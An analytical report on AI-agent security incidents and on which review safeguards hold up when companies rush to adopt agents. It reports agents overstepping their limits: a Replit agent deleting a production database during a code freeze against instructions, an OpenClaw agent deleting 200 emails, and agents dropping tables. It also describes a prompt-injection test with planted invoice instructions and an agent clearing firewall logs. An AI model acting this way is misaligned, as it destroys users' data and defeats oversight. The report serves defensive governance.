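Vercel hosts websites and applications for software developers. In April 2026 it disclosed that an attacker had taken over an employee's Google Workspace account and used it to reach internal systems. According to Vercel (2026), the attack began at Context.ai, a small company whose AI tool the employee used. The attacker could read configuration values that some customers had stored with Vercel, and Vercel told those customers to replace any passwords or keys among those values. Vercel closed the incident in October.

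Context.ai gave its account in a *Security Update* (2026). In June 2025 it had released an "AI Office Suite" whose agents helped users make presentations, documents and spreadsheets and could, with users' permission, act in their other applications. Vercel was not a customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's own settings appear to have allowed this. Each company has an interest in drawing attention to the other's mistakes, but their accounts are consistent.

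The ordinary review for outside suppliers should have applied, but it seems never to have started. According to Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach*, the tool had no contract, went through no supplier checks and appeared in no inventory of third parties. The employee bypassed review, possibly innocently, by clicking through a permission screen that the company's settings allowed. They may not have known that anyone would want to review a document tool.

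A review might not have prevented the theft. Context.ai noticed an intrusion in March and brought in a forensic firm, but it did not learn that the attacker had probably taken users' access tokens until Vercel supplied information in April. Reviewers could hardly have predicted that from a supplier questionnaire. But they could have asked why a tool for making slides needed such broad access, and narrower permissions would have been less useful to the attacker.

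None of these accounts gives the employee's reasons, so they don't show whether novelty played a part. The employee may have been excited about agents, or may simply have had a deadline. Forrester, a research firm that advises companies on risk, blames the missing review on an assumption that a supplier isn't a third party unless the company pays it. That explanation is about price, and would apply equally to a free calendar app. It is plausible, but Forrester doesn't cite anyone at Vercel, so it is an outsider's inference.

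### The deleted database at SaaStr

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live (production) database of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. SaaStr was in a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software, and the user had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and publicly promised the user a refund. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that the refund was a matter of goodwill.

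A check did exist here, but only as an instruction. The agent could still reach the live data, so the freeze depended on the agent obeying it. Wang and colleagues trace the loss to a database that the agent's development work shared with the live site. In their simulation of the incident, current models wiped the live records in about half of the runs when the tests used that database, and in none of 15 runs when the tests used a temporary one. (The models did better inside two commercial coding products, where they stopped and asked for permission.)

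Keeping test systems away from live data is a long-standing rule in software development, and a security analyst who looked at this setup would probably have objected. Neither catalog records whether anyone at SaaStr assessed the agent before using it. The weak decision may also have been Replit's, since Replit ran the platform the agent worked on. If so, a reviewer at SaaStr would have had to ask how the platform separated the test and live databases.

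Nothing in the record of this case shows that anyone considered separating the databases and decided that AI made it unnecessary. The user gave an agent access to a live business system and relied on conversation to control it, as someone who thinks of an agent as a new kind of colleague might well do. But developers gave ordinary scripts access to live databases long before anyone sold agents, usually because it was convenient, so the access alone isn't strong evidence of novelty framing.

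### Amazon's coding agent

Large companies formally review changes to live systems, so their failures are more informative about whether people skip that review. In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour interruption involving Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon makes and sells. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* relays the Financial Times' account, in which one employee calls this and another outage "small but entirely foreseeable".

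Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* reports that employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treats its AI tools as an extension of the engineer who runs them and gives them the same permissions. The engineers involved didn't need a second person to approve the changes, although they normally would.

Amazon disputes much of this. It says that one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, was briefly interrupted in one of its 39 regions, and it denies that a second event affected its cloud business. It blames "misconfigured access controls," saying that the engineer's role had broader permissions than it should have and that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual change.

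Both accounts describe a change to a live system by someone with too much freedom to make it, but they differ over whether AI contributed. Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for production access. Neither side is neutral, since Amazon has a product to protect and the employees, who were anonymous, may have disliked the tool.

If the employees are right, Amazon weakened this check by treating the agent as familiar. An agent that is treated as part of the engineer inherits the engineer's permissions, and nobody asks whether it should have fewer. The cities that put AI through their standard software checks made a similar mistake. If novelty framing were the cause, we would expect people to have set the agent apart from ordinary tools.

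Pressure to adopt AI is a better candidate explanation. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon had set a target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was closely tracking adoption (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). Such a target could make engineers less willing to slow an agent down. But no account connects it to this change, and a company might set a similar target for any tool it wanted staff to learn.

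### A document that does mention novelty

Amazon also provides the only case here in which someone inside the company named novelty as a cause. In March 2026, its retail business called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the contributing factors listed in the briefing note included "novel GenAI usage" for which best practices and safeguards were not yet fully established.

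That wording supports an explanation other than novelty framing. The writer described engineers who had started working in a new way before anyone knew how to check the results. Lack of expertise can explain that gap even if nobody believed that AI deserved an exemption. The company also responded by tightening control. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote that it would add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the shopping site, Fortune (2026) reported from documents obtained by CNBC.

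It is unclear how much AI contributed to the outages. According to CNBC, someone deleted the reference to AI from the document before the meeting. The company may have wanted to hide an embarrassing cause, or somebody may have checked the first draft and found it wrong. According to a later report by Fortune (2026), Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that that incident's cause was "unrelated to AI". Amazon also disputes that it introduced new approval rules.

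Either way, the note is weak evidence that novelty relaxed a review that would otherwise have happened. It is better evidence that existing reviews didn't cover a new practice, and that managers wanted stricter reviews once systems began to fail.

### Approvals that slowed developers down

The least dramatic case is probably the most typical, because nothing went wrong. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers on one team whose coding agents could ask for approval before running each command. The developers had switched off these approval requests because they interrupted routine work and slowed the agents down. The agents could also access credentials for the company's production databases.

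During normal debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from production systems. The tables were temporary, and the developer who had recently created them intended to rebuild them, so the company lost no data. A later review found the deletions authorized and harmless. But no control would have distinguished a temporary table from one that held customer records, so an agent working on a different task could have deleted those records.

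Approving a command is a smaller matter than reviewing a product, but a security team may accept an agent partly because it asks before acting. That judgment no longer holds once users turn off the requests, which in effect waives a condition of the review without anyone authorizing it. If the manufacturer approved its payments agent on the condition that a human releases each payment, and a busy clerk later found a setting that releases them automatically, the company's records would still show an approved agent with a human in control.

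The developers' motive, speed, is clearer here than in the other cases. People have long clicked through security prompts in ordinary software for the same reason. The account comes from employees of a company that sells agent security, who withheld the underlying records and acknowledge that the case doesn't establish how common the behaviour is or what causes it.

The company didn't classify the deletions as security incidents because they were authorized and did no harm. Many similar events presumably never appear in incident catalogs. A researcher who studied only public incidents would therefore see the rare occasions when switching off approvals led to a loss, but not the uneventful days when it saved someone an hour. Those days may explain why developers keep switching approvals off.

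Instructions to an agent can fail even when the person giving them knows the risks. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can install themselves, without a purchase order that might alert a reviewer. An alignment director at Meta, whose field is making AI systems behave as intended, told an OpenClaw assistant only to suggest which emails to delete. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent condensed its record of the conversation, lost the instruction and deleted more than 200 emails. Given her expertise, ignorance of AI is a poor explanation for the incident. But it concerns one person's mailbox, and neither Wang and colleagues nor Hua and colleagues report what review, if any, her employer required.

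### The same kind of breach without AI

In the Vercel case, an employee gave an AI tool sweeping access that no reviewer had approved. This looks like the best candidate for novelty framing, but attackers had used the same weakness in ordinary software years earlier, which makes the lapse harder to attribute to novelty.

When someone connects one application to another, the second application receives an access token that lets it act on the person's behalf without a password. The token stays valid even after the person has forgotten about it. Anyone who steals a supplier's tokens can enter the accounts of everyone who connected the supplier's product, with whatever permissions those people granted.

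GitHub's *Security alert* (2022) describes how an attacker used stolen tokens from Heroku and Travis CI, two services for running and testing software, to download private code from dozens of organizations. GitHub used the services itself, and the attacker got into the systems of npm, a library of shared code that GitHub owns. Neither service was an AI product, and developers routinely connected them to their code.

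In August 2025, attackers did much the same with tokens from Drift, a sales tool that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers exported large volumes of data over about ten days. This comparison is less clean because CyberScoop describes Drift as an AI chat agent.

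| | Heroku and Travis CI, 2022 | Drift, 2025 | Context.ai and Vercel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people connected | Services for running and testing software | A chat agent for sales | An office suite with AI agents |
| AI product | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who connected it | Developers and organizations, including GitHub | Companies that used it for sales | At least one Vercel employee |
| Reported extent | Dozens of organizations lost private code | More than 700 organizations potentially affected | A limited group of Vercel's customers, and potentially hundreds of the tool's other users |

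The 2022 theft shows that loose control over connected applications is enough to cause this kind of damage, which seriously weakens the case for blaming the Vercel breach on novelty. GitHub told its customers in 2022 to check periodically which applications they had authorized and remove those they no longer needed. By 2026 this was ordinary advice, and following it didn't require any understanding of AI.

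The relevant failure at Vercel was a company-wide setting that let employees grant broad permissions. Such settings usually cover every application, so an employee could probably have given the same access to a tool for scheduling meetings. If novelty framing weakens review, people should drop familiar checks when a tool seems new. But that would explain the failure at Vercel only if the company had loosened the setting to let staff try AI tools, and no one has reported that it did.

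Novelty may still matter in two ways that can't be seen in a single breach. Enthusiasm could lead employees to connect more tools than they otherwise would, which gives attackers more chances. It could also make "Allow All" seem reasonable, because the attraction of an agent is that it works across all of a person's applications. The second possibility is hard to separate from the product's design, because an agent that drafts a report from emails, calendars and documents needs to read them however it is advertised.

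### Failures of tools that companies chose

A breach can also happen when a company has reviewed the tool. Cloudflare, which sells internet security services, was one of the companies that lost data through Drift. It found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen material but saw no suspicious use of them. Cloudflare apologized and wrote, "We are responsible for the choice of tools we use". The apology suggests that the company had officially chosen Drift, rather than an employee signing up alone, though it could have done so without examining the tool closely.

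GitHub's use of Heroku or Travis CI supports the same conclusion. GitHub presumably has competent security staff, since its business is storing other people's code, but attackers still stole private code from its subsidiary through a connected service. Reviewers can examine a supplier carefully and approve it for good reasons, and an attacker can still break into it the following year.

The share of incidents that involve unreviewed tools would be weak evidence of whether review works, even if a catalog recorded it. Suppose a large company runs 1,000 agents, of which 900 passed a review. If 1% of the reviewed agents and 5% of the others cause an incident, the company has nine incidents with reviewed agents and five with unreviewed ones, even though the reviewed agents were only a fifth as likely to cause one. Someone who read only the 14 incident reports could easily conclude that the reviews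 were useless, because the reports leave out the 986 agents that caused no trouble.

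## Which safeguards hold up under pressure to adopt

Suppose the manufacturer's finance director has promised the board a working payments agent by the end of the month. Some safeguards now work only if a security analyst is willing to refuse a director. Others, such as permission settings, stay in force unless somebody makes the effort to change them. Settings are generally more dependable when everyone is in a hurry, though they can't replace every other safeguard.

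Nobody seems to have tested competing safeguards under pressure to adopt and measured which ones failed. The available evidence comes from simulations, interviews, weapons programmes and AI developers' own practice, and some of it is limited.

### Access as the trigger for review

If only purchases above a set price trigger a review, a free tool can gain access to confidential records without one, as several US cities found. The alternative is to base the decision to review on what the software can access and do. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes generative AI, which may describe what should happen, from agentic AI, which "can attempt to do it".

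The manufacturer's request form could ask four questions:

- Can the software read confidential data?
- Can it change records, or send anything outside the company?
- Can it prepare or release a payment?
- Can it act without a person confirming?

One "yes" would send the request to the security team, whatever the product costs and whatever the seller calls it. An expensive tool that drafts job advertisements from public information would get four "no" answers and a shorter review.

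Sending every software acquisition through IT staff closes exemptions based on a tool's label and stops tools from bypassing review because they are cheap. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) describes cities that do this and can therefore catch donated tools that other cities miss. This evidence comes from a comparison between organizations, not an experiment.

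Requesters can undermine the form by describing access vaguely, often unintentionally, because few accounts managers know what "full mailbox scope" permits. An administrator should therefore copy the answers from the product's permission screen. Access also grows after approval when a supplier adds features, so the organization must reopen the review whenever a product gains a new permission. These safeguards do not cover employees who never fill in the form.

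### Limits that apply even without a review

Access limits still work when a review was careless or never happened. The most useful limit against bypassing review is a setting that requires an administrator to approve any outside application before it can connect to company accounts. Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 both offer this setting, which could have stopped the sign-up behind the Vercel breach.

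A stricter version of least privilege removes permanent access. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, describe "just-in-time" access, which a system grants for one task and revokes when the task ends. Under "zero standing privilege", an agent has no access between tasks. If the payments agent runs for 30 minutes each morning, a thief who steals its access token at noon can't use it, but one who takes over the agent during the run can still reach everything the agent can.

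The best evidence for access limits is the simulated SaaStr deletion described earlier, in which current models wiped live records only when the tests shared the live database. The models and the task were the same in both setups, so the shared database accounts for the deletions.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, explain that access controls like these can forbid a kind of action, but usually not a sequence of permitted actions. An agent that may read supplier records and send email can leak those records through steps that each look normal. They propose software that checks every action against what the agent has already done. All three work for a company in this field, and their argument is conceptual, with no experiments. For the payments agent, a simpler answer is to withhold permission to send email.

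They are also sceptical of relying on human approval. A person who faces hundreds of requests a day may approve them without reading them, and an attacker can lead an agent to the approval step through a series of harmless-looking actions. Written instructions to the agent are weaker still, because they make a bad action less likely but don't rule it out.

People can get around access limits too. An employee can download invoices and upload them to a chatbot, and an administrator can give in when a director asks for more access. But the director has to ask for something specific, such as the right to release payments, which is harder to justify than a "frontier pilot".

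### What six cyber security agencies advise

CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, and the National Security Agency released joint guidance on AI agents on May 1 with counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They advise keeping agents within existing security frameworks. The payments agent would then get its own identity, a named owner and a place in the company's incident plan, as any other system with access to money should.

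That advice undercuts the main inference behind novelty framing. An analyst doesn't have to wait for a special standard for agents before asking who can log in, what the logs record and how to shut the system off. The agencies do add checks for problems that ordinary software rarely has:

- **Permissions:** verify them at each request, because an approval from start-up may be out of date. Never let an agent change its own.
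- **Human approval:** let designers or operators decide which actions need it, not the agent.
- **Logs:** hold any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it.
- **Tool descriptions:** keep them plain, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. (Sales language can apparently sway the agent as well as the buyer.)

One of their scenarios shows why the rule on logs matters. A company gives an agent wide access so it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

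The agencies also tell organizations to rank an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Until standards and testing mature, they want organizations to put resilience, reversibility and containment before efficiency. So the payments agent should only prepare drafts, even though letting it release money would save more time. A clerk can delete a wrong draft in seconds, but a bank may never recover a transfer to a thief. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also suggest considering simpler solutions, including dropping a low-value process. The manufacturer might not need an agent if its suppliers entered invoices through a web form.

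This is expert advice, and the agencies don't report any trial of it. They list dozens of practices without ranking them, and a company with two security staff can't adopt them all. A hurried manager could cite the list's length as proof that ordinary review is inadequate for agents.

### Finding agents that nobody submitted

Detection is the only safeguard here aimed directly at agents that have already bypassed review. *Detecting Shadow AI* (November 2026) tests Agent Detector, an open-source program that scans Windows computers every hour. The program looks for a combination of signs, such as a process that connects to a known AI service and runs commands on the machine. It doesn't read content or block anything, but a user with an unapproved agent has to acknowledge a notice.

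Its developers, Jeremy Canale and Fabien Soulis, built 12 artificial agents and nine harmless workloads, then ran each five times on one laptop. Three of the harmless programs were "behavioural twins", which ran the same scripts as an agent but connected to a service that had nothing to do with AI. They compared Agent Detector with three simpler methods:

| Method | Agents found in most runs (of 12) | Harmless programs flagged (of 9) |
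|---|---|---|
| Match the names of known AI products | 0 | 0 |
| Flag scripting programs that hold a web connection and run commands | 9 | 4 |
| Flag any program that does so | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The result for product names was zero because the design used only home-made agents. The comparison with the twins is more informative, as it shows that a rule based only on behaviour can't distinguish an agent from a script that does the same things. The tool therefore has to identify the service at the other end of the connection.

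The perfect score overstates how well the tool would do in a company. The developers corrected two of its rules after seeing results from the same test, so some of the cases no longer tested it independently. The tool found two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs, and it never found one of those two when the scan had administrator rights. If nine randomly chosen harmless programs raised no alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 28% at the 95% confidence level.

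The tool also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, another that ran inside a virtual Linux system, and a third that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary. It doesn't cover agents that run entirely in a supplier's cloud, and the payments agent is probably one of these. The accounts manager would connect it to the mailbox through a web page, leaving little on the laptop for a scan to find. The manufacturer would have to check the list of applications connected to its email system to find the agent.

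Canale and Soulis also model why detecting unapproved tools might become urgent. Agents can write scripts and set up other agents, so these tools may multiply without anyone signing up for them. In their illustration, a company retires 5% of its unapproved tools each month while those tools create another 10%. The total eventually grows by 5% a month and doubles about every 14 months. If the company retires 15% a month instead, the total settles at ten tools per employee, which is still ten times the level without agents. Canale and Soulis invented these numbers and know of no measurement of how fast agents create other agents. The model mainly shows that finding unapproved tools helps only if somebody then removes or approves them.

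### Bans and quick approval

A ban on unapproved AI is the simplest response to bypass. Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, modelled what it achieves when employees use personal AI accounts for work. They score the remaining gap in protection from 0 to 1:

gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × share of seven technical controls in use)

The controls include filters that block particular websites and software that stops confidential data from leaving the company. A ban that exists only in writing uses none of these controls, so the gap stays at 0.77. Three controls reduce it to about 0.47, and all seven reduce it to 0.08.

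This result is easy to over-read because the model doesn't represent whether employees obey a ban. Bello and Hastings define the lowest level of governance as a ban without technical controls, so such a ban equals the baseline by definition. They chose the parameters instead of measuring them, and acknowledge that the model's structure guarantees the direction of the result. If the company enforced its ban with website filters, the filters would count as a control in the formula and the gap would shrink.

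Their recommendation to give staff an approved alternative may be right, but their model doesn't test it because it leaves out training and approved tools. There is better evidence from the Australian infrastructure companies, where managers thought an approved chatbot had reduced the risk without ending informal use. In the Melbourne survey, employees under a ban reported more careless use than those with a policy, though the bans may have been a response to carelessness.

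A quick approval route works best when reviewers do most of the work in advance. The manufacturer's security team could approve one agent platform with a few fixed sets of permissions, such as "read one mailbox, send nothing". A request that fits one of these sets would need only a manager's approval and a check of the settings, perhaps within two working days. Any other request would go through full review.

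Teams usually defeat a fast approval route by stretching it to cover more than it was meant for. For example, a team gets fast approval for an agent that reads invoices, then asks for "one small change" that lets it create payments. Fixed permission sets help because the change falls outside the set allowed on that route. The route also fails if the approved tool is much worse than what employees can get at home.

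### Reviewers who can refuse

Lenient review is often a problem of authority. US bank regulators addressed it in their 2011 guidance with "effective challenge", meaning critical examination by objective, informed people who can get changes made. Effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. An analyst reviewing a payments agent lacks the right incentives if their bonus depends on its launch, competence if they have never heard of prompt injection, and influence if the finance director can ignore their report.

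The clearest evidence that a reviewer's influence matters comes from the city interviews. Rebecca had the authority to turn down a secretive supplier, while reviewers without that authority could not stop a purchase. This evidence comes from only a handful of interviews, but the mechanism is plausible.

AI developers have begun to build similar arrangements. OpenAI's nonprofit board has a safety committee that can halt a model's release. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign tracking the company's restructuring, the committee's chair testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. This suggests the power is real, although we can't tell from two requests how many releases warranted a delay. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot that brings in assessors from four outside organizations, with rules for resolving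 disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods.

An executive can defeat independent reviewers without overruling them, by cutting their budget, sending them the file the night before a launch, or letting the supplier withhold its test results. The manufacturer could make this harder by having the analyst report to someone other than the finance director. It could also refuse approval while evidence is missing, so that delay no longer helps whoever is withholding it.

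### Waivers that run out

Some cases are urgent, and if a company allows no waivers, people will probably bypass the review instead. A waiver does less damage if it records who accepts the risk, which check they are dropping, why, and when the waiver expires. A director who has to sign for a missing penetration test may decide to delay the project by a week so that the test can be done.

An expiry date works only if it takes effect automatically. An email reminder is easy to ignore at a busy time of year. If the payments agent's account switches itself off after 60 days, the person who wants to keep it has to act, rather than the security team. Some checks should never be waived. For the manufacturer, these would include the limit on releasing money and the ban on changing suppliers' bank details.

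The evidence for requiring written justifications is weak. GitLab and the US budget office already require them, but neither has published results showing that they prevent bad waivers. The obvious way around the rule is to renew a waiver every 60 days until nobody remembers the original problem. Allowing only one renewal, and requiring a more senior signature for it, would at least make that visible. The register would also show whether agents get more waivers than comparable software, which outsiders can't check for the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board.

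### Testing whether a technology is ready

Defence and space agencies have long bought technology that hardly anyone has used before. They use technology readiness assessments, in which a team rates each critical technology from 1 (someone has observed the basic principles) to 9 (it has worked in real operation). Level 6 means that engineers have demonstrated a system in conditions like those it will face.

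GAO's *TRA Guide*, from the US Government Accountability Office, compares four products. The figures come from GAO's *Best Practices*, a 1999 report.

| Product | Readiness of critical technologies at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3–5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armor submunition | 2–3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar car | 8 | None | None |

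Four products can't establish how much immature technology adds to a project's cost. The Comanche, a combat helicopter with five unproven technologies, was a harder project than a car with new cruise control, and GAO notes that changes in its scope and funding also raised its cost. The US Army's later Future Combat Systems programme fits the same pattern. It had spent five years and $12 billion when GAO found that 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature, and the Army cancelled it in 2011.

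New technologies get closer scrutiny in these assessments, since newness is one of the criteria for choosing what to assess. GAO says that an assessment can protect managers from "being coerced to accept immature technologies", and warns that they may accept unready technology because its promised performance helps them win funding. An independent team should therefore do the rating and deliver its report before the decision, with management's response and any dissent attached. GAO cites a statute that requires an independent review before a major weapons programme enters full development, and a requirement in statute is harder to drop than one in department policy.

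For the payments agent, the rating should apply to the connection between the agent and the manufacturer's accounting software. That connection may never have run, even if the underlying model has worked at thousands of companies. Experts told GAO that a rating stays valid for only one to six months, depending on how quickly the technology changes. Reviewers can sensibly answer the argument that AI evolves too fast for guidance by setting approvals to expire soon instead of giving up on them.

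An optimistic team can still inflate a rating, and using a number makes a guess look more precise than it is. A safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, makes the team's reasoning easier to challenge. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes such cases as an aspiration and expresses doubt that they can easily be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

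### Release in stages

Staged release suits a manager with a deadline because something goes live early while the risk stays small. For example, a clinic could let an AI system prescribe acne creams from a short list. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions after they were issued for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

A simple calculation shows what those numbers can catch, if the physician spots every error:

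| True rate of serious errors | Chance of seeing one in 100 patients | Chance of seeing one in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |

The stages should reveal a common fault but could easily miss a rare one. The short list of treatments limits the harm from any fault they miss, so the two safeguards work well together.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out separate protections for its own models at three stages, which are research, staff use and public release. Researchers first keep a model in an isolated environment. For staff use, the company tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. For public release, it adds protection against large-scale misuse.

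Some evidence suggests that the middle stage is useful. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited staff use of a model built for long tasks exposed kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from what it learned. A longer review beforehand might not have found these failures, because nobody yet knew to look for them.

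A company could also wait a fixed time, such as 14 days, before giving a newly released model access to its live systems. A fixed period is easy to verify, and nobody has to win an argument for caution with each release. But waiting doesn't reveal faults unless someone uses the time to test the model. The company can also shorten the period when a competitor gets ahead.

A staged rollout fails as a safeguard when a pilot grows without anyone deciding that it should. If the rules can only loosen, whatever the results, the stages merely delay full approval. The May guidance recommends continuous evaluation, with results that can reduce an agent's access as well as extend it.

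### How the safeguards compare

Permission settings and automatic expiry seem to hold up best under pressure, because they stay in force even if a busy or frightened employee does nothing. Independent reviewers are harder to protect, but they are still needed to judge the quality of a supplier's evidence, which settings can't do.

| Safeguard | Route it closes | Evidence | How people defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
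| Review triggered by access | Exemption; bypass through low price | Contrast between cities | Understate the access; add features later |
| Access limits and administrator approval | Bypass through connected accounts; limits harm from the other routes | Simulated incidents | Move data by hand; persuade an administrator |
| Detection tools | Bypass | One small test on one laptop | Run the agent in the cloud or only briefly |
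| Quick approved route | Bypass | Interviews and surveys; the model of bans doesn't test it | Stretch an approval to cover new uses |
| Reviewers who can refuse | Lenient review | City interviews; two requests for delay at OpenAI | Withhold evidence, time or budget |
| Expiring waivers | Waiver | Existing rules, without results | Renew repeatedly |
| Readiness assessment | Lenient review | Four products and some case studies | Inflate the rating; rely on an old one |
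| Staged release | Lenient review, including faults that nobody foresaw | One OpenAI case; arithmetic | Let the pilot grow; stop reading the checks |

### The payments agent goes through review

The manufacturer receives 600 invoices a month, averaging $1,500 each, or about 30 invoices and $45,000 per working day. The agent costs $200 a month, too little to trigger a review under a price threshold. But the accounts manager answers "yes" to three of the four questions on the form, so the agent goes to the security team.

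The agent doesn't fit any fixed permission set because it creates payments. On day 2, an administrator sets up a test account with copies of last month's 600 invoices and no connection to the bank. If the agent matches all 600 correctly, the team can be fairly confident that its error rate on similar invoices is below one in 200. The analyst also adds 20 fake invoices with hidden instructions, such as "our bank details have changed, use this account".

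The finance director, who wants to impress the board, asks for access to the whole mail system and the right to release payments under $1,000. The analyst refuses both. The director can appeal to the chief information officer in writing but doesn't. By day 10 the two sides have agreed on these limits:

| Resource | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Supplier mailbox | Read messages, but not send or delete them |
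| Other mailboxes | Nothing |
| Purchase orders | Read them |
| Payments | Create drafts of up to $10,000 each and $60,000 a day |
| Supplier bank details | Nothing; the payment system fills in the account on file |
| Its own permissions | Nothing; access ends after each morning's run |

The supplier is a young company without an independent audit report. The director signs a waiver that gives the reason and expires after 60 days, when the agent's account shuts off automatically. The waiver covers only the audit report, so all the limits stay in place.

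On day 11 the agent starts on live invoices, and the director has a working deployment to show the board. A clerk compares each of the first 100 draft payments with its invoice and purchase order before releasing it, which takes three or four days. For the next 400, the clerk fully checks drafts above $2,000 before release and the rest the next day. After that, the clerk still releases every payment but fully checks a random 30 a week. If two drafts in one week were addressed to the wrong supplier, the clerk would go back to fully checking every draft.

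Without the limits, an attacker who took control of the agent could send money to any account until somebody noticed. Now the attacker could create at most $60,000 of false drafts a day, and a clerk would have to release them. Any money released would go to real suppliers, who can usually return it. The attacker could still read the supplier mailbox, so the review has reduced the potential damage but not eliminated it.

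### What review costs

Security teams rarely calculate the cost of delay. If staff need ten minutes per invoice, the agent saves 100 hours a month, worth $4,000 at $40 an hour. Subtracting about 20 hours of the clerk's work ($800) and the $200 subscription leaves $3,000 a month. Waiting ten working days therefore costs about $1,500 in lost savings. Fifteen hours of reviewers' time at $80 an hour adds $1,200, for a total of $2,700.

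If the main danger is a $60,000 fraud, the $2,700 review pays for itself when it lowers the chance of that fraud by at least 4.5 percentage points. Nobody knows the real probability, but a reduction of that size seems plausible for an agent that could otherwise release money. The same review would not be worth $2,700 for a tool that summarizes trade news and could do perhaps $2,000 of harm.

Keeping payments reversible costs money because it takes 20 hours of a clerk's time each month. Letting the agent release payments alone would save most of that time, or up to $9,600 a year. Keeping the clerk is worthwhile if it prevents one $60,000 loss about every six years.

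The least visible harm is the shadow use that a slow review can cause. Imagine 40 employees who want agents, and suppose that each week 5% of those still waiting give up and connect one without asking. About seven would do so during a four-week review, and about one during a two-day review. Suppose also that an agent has a 5% chance of causing an incident if it is unreviewed, 1% after a thorough four-week review and 1.5% after a quick two-day review. The company should then expect two incidents with no review, about 0.68 with the thorough review and about 0.64 with the quick one. On these invented numbers, the quick review is slightly safer overall because more people wait for it.
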